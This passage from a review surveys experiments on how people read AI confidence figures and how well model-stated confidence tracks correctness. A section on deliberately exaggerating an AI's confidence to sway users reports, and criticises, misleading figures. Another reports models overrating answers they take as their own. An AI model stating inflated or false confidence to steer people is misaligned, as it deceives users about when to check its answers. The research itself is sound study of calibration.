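Tan's experiment also differed from the others in that each participant experienced only one delay, so nobody could compare a slow reply with a fast one from the same assistant. In the other experiments, response times varied from one choice to the next. The tasks may matter too. Finding stripes or comparing populations has one right answer, and someone who knows it should be quick. A good slogan takes work, so a wait may seem appropriate.

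Tan and colleagues describe earlier research that supports the effort interpretation. Users of AI image generators often thought a longer wait meant the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated the resulting images higher although the content was identical. In another study, showing a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust.

Some chatbots display their "thinking" while users wait. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people commonly described a chatbot's thinking time as a sign of effort. When the display was emotionally supportive, they felt that the chatbot was pausing to understand their needs. When it emphasized expertise, they described a more mechanical effort to produce a good suggestion, and said they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to accept what it suggested. Users who see such a display could conclude that the chatbot has double-checked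 its answer, like the interviewee who took high confidence to mean that. These descriptions don't show whether people would check an answer less.

Outside the laboratory, longer answers usually take longer to appear. At the speed Tan and colleagues used, 25 tokens per second, a 100-word explanation takes roughly five seconds to appear after the first word, and a nine-word statement takes about half a second. If length makes an answer more believable and slowness makes the AI seem less sure, the two effects could partly cancel. An experiment could separate them by giving each participant factual answers of different lengths with different delays. After each answer, participants would rate how sure the AI was, how much work it had done and how likely the answer was to be right.

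### Sounding sure and being right

Some experiments have asked people both how confident an AI seems and how likely it is to be right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person who can see a target pattern describes puzzle pieces to an AI, which has to pick them out of 24 similar ones. 210 people read recorded exchanges from the point of view of the person describing the pieces. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the AI had picked the right piece and how confident it sounded. The AI was right about 36% of the time.

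The researchers changed what people could see but kept the AI's choices the same:

| What people saw | Likely to be right | Sounded confident | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 67.3 | 85.7 | 57% |
| Description, with doubt added to about half the wrong choices | 56.1 | 58.5 | 36% |
| Description, with doubt added when the model was unsure | 61.5 | 56.6 | 50% |
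| Original message and the AI's puzzle board | 53.7 | 83.3 | 30% |

A precise description of the piece made people less likely to think the choice was right, but the AI sounded just as confident to them. Showing them the board had a similar but larger effect. People can therefore think an AI sounds sure of itself but is probably wrong.

The description added only about five words to the message, but people could compare them with the instruction. The extra text made people believe the answers less, because most of the original answers were wrong and the description exposed this. Whether a longer answer makes readers too confident may therefore depend on whether they can check the added text.

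Expressions of doubt lowered both ratings. On the wrong choices where the researchers added doubt, the confidence rating fell by 50 points, from 86.5 with the description alone to 36.3. The rating of how likely the AI was to be right fell by 17 points, from 63.4 to 46.1. People treated the AI's doubt as evidence about its answer, but their rating of how likely it was to be right fell only about a third as much as their rating of its confidence.

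The researchers knew which choices were wrong, so they could add doubt to only those. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to decide where to add doubt, 69% of the marked choices were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all choices. The AI sounded about as unsure overall as when the researchers chose where to add doubt, but people accepted more wrong choices and fewer right ones. They accepted the right choices marked as doubtful 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same choices without the added doubt. The size of this drop is uncertain because the comparison included only 13 choices.

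Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, used questions closer to what people ask chatbots. In their study, 599 people each read 18 replies to general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were right and some were wrong, and in four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 were refusals. For each reply, people used a slider to complete the sentence "I think the AI is ____ % confident about its answer" and rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

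People attributed the most confidence to right answers, less to wrong ones and the least to refusals. They also rated right answers as more accurate than wrong ones, by about 0.8 points. The researchers had prompted the models to write wrong answers that resembled the right ones in topic and format, so presentation probably doesn't fully explain the differences between them. People probably thought the AI was less sure when they suspected the answer was wrong.

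In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, participants similarly attributed an average confidence of 55 to right choices and 45 to wrong ones, although nobody had told them which were which. They may have been applying what they know about people, who often sense when they have made an easy mistake. Chatbots may not sense their mistakes in this way.

In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, learning that a choice was probably wrong hardly affected the confidence rating. One reason may be that the researchers asked different questions. People can judge how confident an AI *sounds* from its message, which stays the same when they see the puzzle board. To judge how confident it *is*, they have to guess at more than the message shows, so they may use everything they know, including whether the answer looks right. A reader can therefore say a chatbot sounds certain and also suspect it is guessing.

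Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusing some questions makes an AI's other answers seem more reliable. If an assistant refuses when it is unsure, its remaining answers should be right more often. But participants didn't rate the AI's answers as more accurate, or the AI as more confident in them, when it sometimes refused. They were right in this experiment, because the researchers assigned refusals without regard to difficulty, and half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. An assistant that refused only when it was likely to be wrong might earn more trust in its other answers, once users had seen enough of them.

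People were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they could partly tell that the wrong answers were less accurate. They also tended to be more satisfied when the AI seemed more confident. Training on users' preferences may already favor convincing explanations, and these findings suggest it could also favor sounding sure.

None of these experiments showed people a percentage. Adding "90% confident" would presumably make the AI seem surer, but might do much less to convince people that the answer is right. This could be one reason the difference between 85% and 30% mattered so little in Warren and colleagues' screenshot experiment, but it can't be the only one. If people had responded to those percentages as they did to the expressions of doubt in the puzzle experiment, their accuracy ratings would have differed by about 0.75 points on the five-point scale. The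 actual difference was 0.15. Asking participants how confident the chatbot seemed would show whether the percentage had made it seem surer without making its answer more believable.

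## Whether users notice when the figures are wrong

Someone who reads "90% confident" as a track record can check it against experience if they find out which answers were wrong. If only 70% of the answers marked 90% turn out to be right, this user can learn to treat 90% as 70%, but that takes a fair number of answers. After ten answers, the user will typically have seen three mistakes, and a perfectly calibrated assistant would make at least that many about 7% of the time. After twenty answers with six mistakes, that chance falls to about 1%. If the true rate is 80%, the user needs around fifty answers to get evidence nearly as strong.

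### Learning what the figures are worth

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this kind of learning with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched colored dots move for one second. They then saw which color the AI had picked as the most numerous, along with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately, earning a cent for each correct judgment. Each color had the same number of dots, so people could beat chance only by learning how the confidence figures related to the AI's accuracy.

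The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence figures differed:

| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

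People corrected well for figures that were too high or too low. The group given overconfident figures accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of the group that saw it still got no more than 60% of their judgments right, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. They seem to have ended up ignoring the figure rather than learning that high confidence was a bad sign.

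Li and Steyvers model this as reinforcement learning, in which people adjust their expectations after each outcome according to how much it surprised them. In the model, a user first translates the stated confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the user's baseline trust and $w$ is their sensitivity to the figure. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes the figure at face value. A positive $b$ raises every estimate. If $w$ is zero, the user ignores the figure, and if $w$ is negative, their estimate falls as the figure rises.

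The user then learns the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and updates both numbers:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad\quad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The difference $g - v$ is the surprise. The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ control how much the user adjusts, and they can differ between right and wrong answers.

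On average, participants began with $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, so they treated a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 90% as 89%. Suppose the AI then states 90% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong. With the model's estimated learning rates for errors in the overconfident group (0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$), $b$ falls to 0.19 and $w$ to 0.59. The user now treats 50% as 55% and 90% as 82%.

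People who used the overconfident AI changed their baseline trust more after its errors than after its correct answers, while people who used the underconfident AI changed theirs more after correct answers. This makes sense because confident errors are the best evidence of overconfidence, and correct answers given with low confidence figures are the best evidence of underconfidence.

The task was easier than learning when to trust a real chatbot, because the figures separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. The token probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured in chatbots had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Judging from the distributions in the paper, the overconfident AI's answers were right about a quarter of the time when marked 70%, about 95% of the time when marked 80%, and nearly always when marked 90%. Participants only had to learn to accept answers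 marked 80% or higher. They did not have to learn that answers marked 90% were right only 70% of the time, which is the kind of correction that users of an overconfident chatbot would need to make.

### Without feedback

An earlier experiment suggests that people rarely notice miscalibration without feedback. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had 126 people identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten photos without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then identified 30 more.

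In a second experiment, another 126 people got help with the first ten photos. The researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, gave feedback on each photo, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end.

| AI | Recognized the problem, without help | Recognized it, with help | Accuracy gained from advice, without help | Accuracy gained, with help |
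|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The 26% and 29% are slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. But participants couldn't have detected the problem from ten photos. Even someone who knew every correct answer would have seen the AI get about seven of ten right, and an AI that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in about a third of such sets. Most participants said the AI was well calibrated, a reasonable assumption given what they had seen.

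The 74% and 76% figures don't show that feedback works, because the researchers had already told these participants the answer. Li and Steyvers's newer experiment is better evidence, since its participants weren't told.

Knowing that the AI's confidence figures were wrong didn't improve people's decisions. They needed to adjust the figures by ten points and keep the same opinion of the AI's accuracy, but they trusted its predictions less. Trust fell by about one standard deviation when the AI was overconfident and two-thirds of one when it was underconfident. The drop for the underconfident AI is especially odd, because such an AI is better than its figures suggest. For the overconfident AI, the explanation people received may have contributed to the drop, since its example was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the actual size.

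General warnings may have a similar effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, warnings about the risks of language models lowered trust but didn't significantly change how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on one (3.85 out of 5 with a warning, 3.97 without). These self-ratings don't show whether the warnings improved people's decisions.

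*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested the effect of feedback in conversations. With feedback, a chatbot that had always given right answers persuaded people 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always given wrong answers. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded people 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot's record made no difference.

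But feedback didn't fully protect people. In the first experiment, some students had four conversations in which a chatbot argued for the wrong answer, and they learned the right answer after each one. In a fifth conversation, about a question they had been unsure of, 61% still switched to the chatbot's answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Afterwards they rated how often the chatbot had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7. People can apparently know that a chatbot is unreliable and still find its next argument convincing.

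The chatbot gave no percentages, and its arguments may have been more persuasive than a bare figure would be. But most users resemble these students more than the people watching dots, because they ask chatbots about things they don't know and rarely get prompt feedback.

### After a run of confident errors

Warren and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after a single wrong answer. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) earlier tested whether trust recovers as people keep using a system. Participants saw 60 questions about made-up facts, each with an AI's answer and a confidence figure. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result.

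Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time, and all its answers with confidence above 55% were right. But after ten questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a stated confidence between 70% and 100%. The confidence figures then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors instead of five.

| Confident errors | Average earnings per question afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
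|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

After seeing five errors, people eventually judged the answers almost as well as the group that saw none, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own judgment, and they sometimes judged that the AI was wrong. A low bet therefore shows that they felt less able to use the confidence figure.

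This caution cost them money. Because wins and losses were the same size, anyone more than 50% sure of a judgment would earn the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. But participants could not know that the run of errors was over, and outside an experiment it might have been sensible to wait longer before trusting the figures again.

Correct answers given with low confidence harmed people's bets less than confident errors did. But five correct answers marked between 10% and 40% reduced later earnings almost as much as those errors, from 5.2 cents per question to 4.2.

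Mistrust also spread from one topic to another. When the confident errors were all in math or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. So a user who catches a chatbot making a confident mistake about a film may also trust its medical answers somewhat less.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found a similar effect for beliefs about overall accuracy. They had 240 people do ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. After each round, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. An estimate ten points higher at the end of one task went with an estimate three to four points higher at the start of the next.

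The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + r}{S + r + m}$$

Here $p_0$ is the person's starting estimate, $r$ and $m$ are the numbers of right answers and mistakes seen, and $S$ is the number of past answers the starting estimate counts as. Someone who starts at 70% with $S = 10$ and then sees three right answers and seven mistakes should end at (7 + 3) / 20, or 50%. Participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the rule implied, so this person would end at about 60%.

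In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers found that this average combines two kinds of response. People left their estimate unchanged after 67% of the rounds, and when they did change it, they moved it about as far as the rule implied. The second result is partly due to leaving out the rounds with no change, which necessarily makes the average change larger. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, since people may not bother to move a slider by two points. But those who never changed an estimate were about 30 points off the AI's actual accuracy by the end of a task, compared with 21 points for everyone else.

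Outside experiments, many people say that mistakes don't affect their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about the false statements that language models sometimes make, 49% of participants said encountering them had not changed their trust. Another 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some who reported no change may already have expected mistakes. Some who reported a large drop apparently hadn't known about the problem until the survey showed them an example.

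### Labels that match the answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from calibrated confidence, but its definition of "calibrated" explains much of that benefit. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. A phrase in Italian described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers used words rather than percentages because they thought people might interpret the same percentage differently.

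In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, the AI was right on ten of 20 puzzles. They counted its advice as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (seven puzzles). The other five had medium confidence. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

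Anyone who uses the labels will produce a difference like this. Someone who always follows high-confidence advice and always ignores low-confidence advice would adopt all the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones on the calibrated puzzles, and do the opposite on the miscalibrated puzzles. The result therefore confirms that people respond to confidence labels, but the size of the difference depends on how the researchers sorted the puzzles.

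Calibration describes many answers together, so a single wrong answer given with high confidence doesn't necessarily mean an AI is miscalibrated. Every participant used the same AI, which gave high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones on eight puzzles but did the reverse on seven, little better than chance. So the experiment doesn't show how much people would gain from an AI with well-calibrated confidence.

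Participants rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 out of 4, compared with 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match. But people can sometimes recognize the right answer to a puzzle when they see it, which alone could make a right answer with a high label seem more useful. The labels themselves had a larger effect. Advice labeled high confidence had an average rating of 2.48, compared with 1.87 for advice labeled low confidence.

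### Exaggerating on purpose

If people give too little weight to good advice, a developer could help them by overstating the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing income level from census data. Participants answered on a slider, saw the AI's answer and confidence on the same slider, and could then adjust their own answer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% to 73%.

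The researchers first recorded how people responded to roughly calibrated advice. About half the time, people didn't change their answer at all. The researchers trained a model to predict these responses and used it to find the exaggeration that would help people most. If $p$ is the AI's original confidence in the answer it favors, the confidence $c$ that people see is given by

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \beta + \alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

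With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.54$, for example, 70% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 94%. The AI's answers and their order from least to most confident stay the same.

According to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from the researchers' university, exaggerating the AI's confidence raised people's final accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, depending on the task. Moderate confidence figures of 60% to 70% had often failed to change people's minds, even when the AI was more reliable than they were. Exaggeration helped most on tasks involving paintings and cities, where the AI was most accurate.

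Fregosi and colleagues tested an AI whose confidence labels were often reversed, which makes it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones. They present their results as a warning against exaggerating confidence, but that is a different problem because it makes calibration worse without affecting how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones.

The 2024 photo experiment is a stronger counterexample, because raising the average confidence from 70% to 80% reduced the benefit of the advice from 11.9 points to 7.2. One likely reason is that people working alone got about 65% of the photos right, so an AI with 70% accuracy wasn't much better, and following it more often meant replacing more of their own correct answers with its mistakes. A chatbot developer can't easily tell which case applies, since the same answer may go to a beginner and to an expert.

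The main objection to exaggerating confidence is that it makes the stated number false, whether users take it as the chance that this answer is right or as a track record. A false number can mislead users who rely on it to decide whether to check the answer. If the true chance of being right is 70%, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as having to check. Stating 80% raises the apparent threshold to five times, so someone for whom a mistake would be four times as bad would wrongly skip the check. Li and colleagues add that a company could use the same method to steer people towards choices that serve its own interests.

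Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't ready for practical use. Zou told Stanford HAI that even perfectly calibrated advice can't prevent bad outcomes if people ignore it because it seems vague. But a developer could address that problem honestly by keeping the true percentage and adding a recommendation that tests support, such as "this is more reliable than most people's own guess".

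The benefit of exaggeration might also fade with use. Participants knew that the AI was about 80% accurate overall, but they got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the figures were too high. Li and Steyvers's participants did get feedback, and they learned to correct for such figures. In their model, the formula that converts stated confidence into the user's own estimate has the same form as the exaggeration formula, so a user who reached $b = -0.54$ and $w = 1$ would turn 80% back into 70%. The developer would then have to exaggerate further to get the same effect, which would mislead new users even more if they took the figure literally.

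## What the percentage a model states tracks

When asked how sure it is, a model may state a percentage that depends on something other than the chance that its answer is right. Researchers can investigate this by recording the percentage and testing what it predicts.

### Keeping an answer or withholding it

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is right and whether it will commit to that answer. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, either with one of ten labels or with a number from 0 to 100. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know". The prompt for the confidence rating did not mention this later choice.

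Four of the eight models answered straight away (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched off). The other four reasoned first (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning on). Kumaran calculated the difference between two AUCs:

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Stated confidence separated kept answers from withheld ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and type of rating, the average difference in AUC was 0.16, as it would be if the two AUCs were 0.76 and 0.60. For token probabilities, in the models that answered straight away, the difference was only 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

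Kumaran asked only those four models for numbers from 0 to 100. The median difference for these numbers was 0.20. The numbers predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. One combination was excluded because Gemma 4 answered "100" more than 98% of the time.

A difference like this could arise even if the number were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, the rating would predict that decision perfectly but would still predict correctness only roughly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each label rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

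This doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation. If a model's misjudgment of an answer affects both its rating and its later decision, the remainder will predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran points out that in several cases the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which random misjudgments wouldn't produce. But the average AUC was 0.47, close to chance.

A simple classifier applied to Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered predicted the model's later decision to give or withhold the answer (AUC 0.94) better than it predicted whether the answer was correct (AUC 0.66). Kumaran then shifted this activity in the direction associated with low stated confidence, after removing what that direction shared with token probabilities. The model withheld more answers, so the link between stated confidence and commitment seems to be at least partly causal.

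These results give the conviction reading some support, because the number indicates how likely the model is to stand by its answer. But in this experiment the model only had to make a single choice, with nothing at stake. A user who hears conviction in "I'm 90% sure" may imagine a stronger commitment, like that of an adviser who would be embarrassed to be wrong.

The single-answer reading is weaker because the stated percentage is a poorer indicator of correctness than token probabilities, which the user can't see. The percentage still carries some information about correctness because it tracks commitment, and the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination of model and question set.

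### The same answer, presented as the user's

The chance that an answer is right shouldn't depend on who gave it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes an experiment in which researchers showed six open models exam questions with an answer either in the assistant's previous reply or in the user's message. They then asked the models for the percentage chance that the answer was right.

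The percentages averaged 18.1 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B, and was 11.2 points for GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study. The six open models also showed the effect on mathematical word problems (10.1 points) and on questions about common misconceptions (8.0 points). The prompts asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may account for part of the difference.

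The one sensible reason for a model to favor its own answers is that an answer it picked is more likely to be right than one picked at random. That reason didn't apply here because the researchers filled in each of the four options in turn, though the model had no way to detect this. Its ratings were also inconsistent. The percentages for four competing answers should add up to 100%, but the totals were well above that, especially when the answers appeared to be the model's own.

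As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a percentage. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.179 on average for the open models and by 0.087 for GPT-5.2. But three of the four options are always wrong, so almost any drop in confidence would improve calibration in this test. The open models' first choices were right 58% to 83% of the time. Lowering the percentages for those answers by 18 points would help only if those figures were too high by about that much.

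### Reasoning models

Users who can read a model's reasoning may judge its confidence from the wording. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this wording matches internal confidence in seven open models. They did not ask the models for percentages. Another AI model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence from token probabilities, from the model's internal activity, and from how often the model produced a consistent step when rerun from the same point.

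How well the model's wording matched its internal confidence depended on how that confidence was estimated. Over whole chains of reasoning, the decisiveness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with estimates from token probabilities but only 0.10 with estimates from consistency. There may be no single "internal confidence" for the wording to match.

The wording also changed much less than accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of competition mathematics problems right, but 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. The average decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

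Training a model to reason made its wording less decisive without lowering its internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence based on token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Prompts that had made other models' wording match their internal confidence more closely had almost no effect on reasoning models.

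The ratings that reasoning models give their finished answers seem to behave much like those of other models. Kumaran found a median difference of 0.16 between predicting commitment and predicting correctness in the reasoning models, but tested only labels. Token probabilities are a poorer standard of comparison here because a reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before writing it down. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did.

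### Small models that nearly always state the maximum

In some small models, the stated percentage hardly varies. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B a thousand trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, but only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (AUC 0.554). A classifier using the model's internal activity reached about 0.81, so the model contained information about whether its answers were right that was missing from its percentages.

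*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested another small model, Qwen3-4B, with questions about short stories. In one story, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. The story doesn't give enough information to answer. When the researchers asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, the model gave a 5 for 80% of such unanswerable questions. When it answered in words, it expressed unwarranted certainty in only 14%, and when it had the option of saying "I don't know", it gave a definite answer in 27%.

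The 80% may exaggerate the problem. The researchers asked for a score without first asking for an answer, and a model could reasonably be certain that the story doesn't settle the question. When they strengthened 20 internal features associated with uncertainty, they corrected 32 of the 34 mistakes in the model's wording but only 1 of the 241 in its scores. Either the scores are hard to change or the model was answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

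### Large commercial models

Some large commercial models use much more of the scale. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some questions involved calculation or picturing how objects move. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

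They measured the stated percentages with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses every answer and always states 25% has an expected score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

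The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so a good score could simply reflect knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its percentages helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But this test made that fairly easy. A model can state 25% for the color of the kiosk, which nobody could know, and still fail to state lower percentages for its wrong answers on ordinary questions.

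The same models are much less well calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI, a company that publishes results for the test, calculates calibration error from each model's stated confidence, using a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large differences. The article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists its results as of February 2026:

| Model | Right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50 points |
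| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 was almost certainly far too confident on this test, although it was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. Some of this test's official answers may be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

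More recent models also differ from each other. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six commercial models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The models could search either a folder with only the relevant documents or a full folder that also contained irrelevant ones. For two of the models, the answers with a stated confidence of 90 to 100 came out as follows:

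| Model | Folder | Answers stated at 90–100 | Average figure | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | relevant documents | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | full | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | relevant documents | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | full | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

Fable 5 also stated lower figures more often, and they were informative. With the full folder, only one of the six answers it rated below 60 was right. Sorting the answers into Sánchez's four ranges of confidence gives an AUC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though these are rough estimates from a small set of questions. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format, so both models were probably right somewhat more often than the table shows.

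GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes states confidence far below 98%. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science and had them state their confidence in each proof before a separate program checked it. At the model's second-highest reasoning setting, the program accepted 15.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs. Its calibration error was 4.3 points, so its average confidence was at most about 20%.

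Claude Opus 4.8 had an even lower error of 2.0 points at one setting, but the checker accepted only 2.3% of its proofs, so it could have done about as well by stating 2% confidence in every proof.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, and the results may not apply to those models. Even across these tests, calibration varied so much with the type of question that one test's results are a poor guide to another's.

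### Can training make the figures better?

Training can make a small model's percentages more informative. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and set a target percentage for each question based on the number of right answers. The target was 95% if all ten were right and 5% if none were. The planned version of the training used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

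Cacioli then included all 2,000 questions, which had not been part of the plan, and the AUC rose to 0.774. The model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22% of the time. The percentages were still badly calibrated, but a user could have learned from them which answers to check. The training also lowered the share of right answers from 57.2% to 49.7%.

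In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training questions, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored one answer over the others, so, like self-consistency, they can miss mistakes the model makes repeatedly. A user with an unusual question cannot tell which kind of confidence they are seeing.

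More reasoning may also help. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and 0.117 at its standard one. The high setting brought no further improvement (0.121).

### How the users' readings compare

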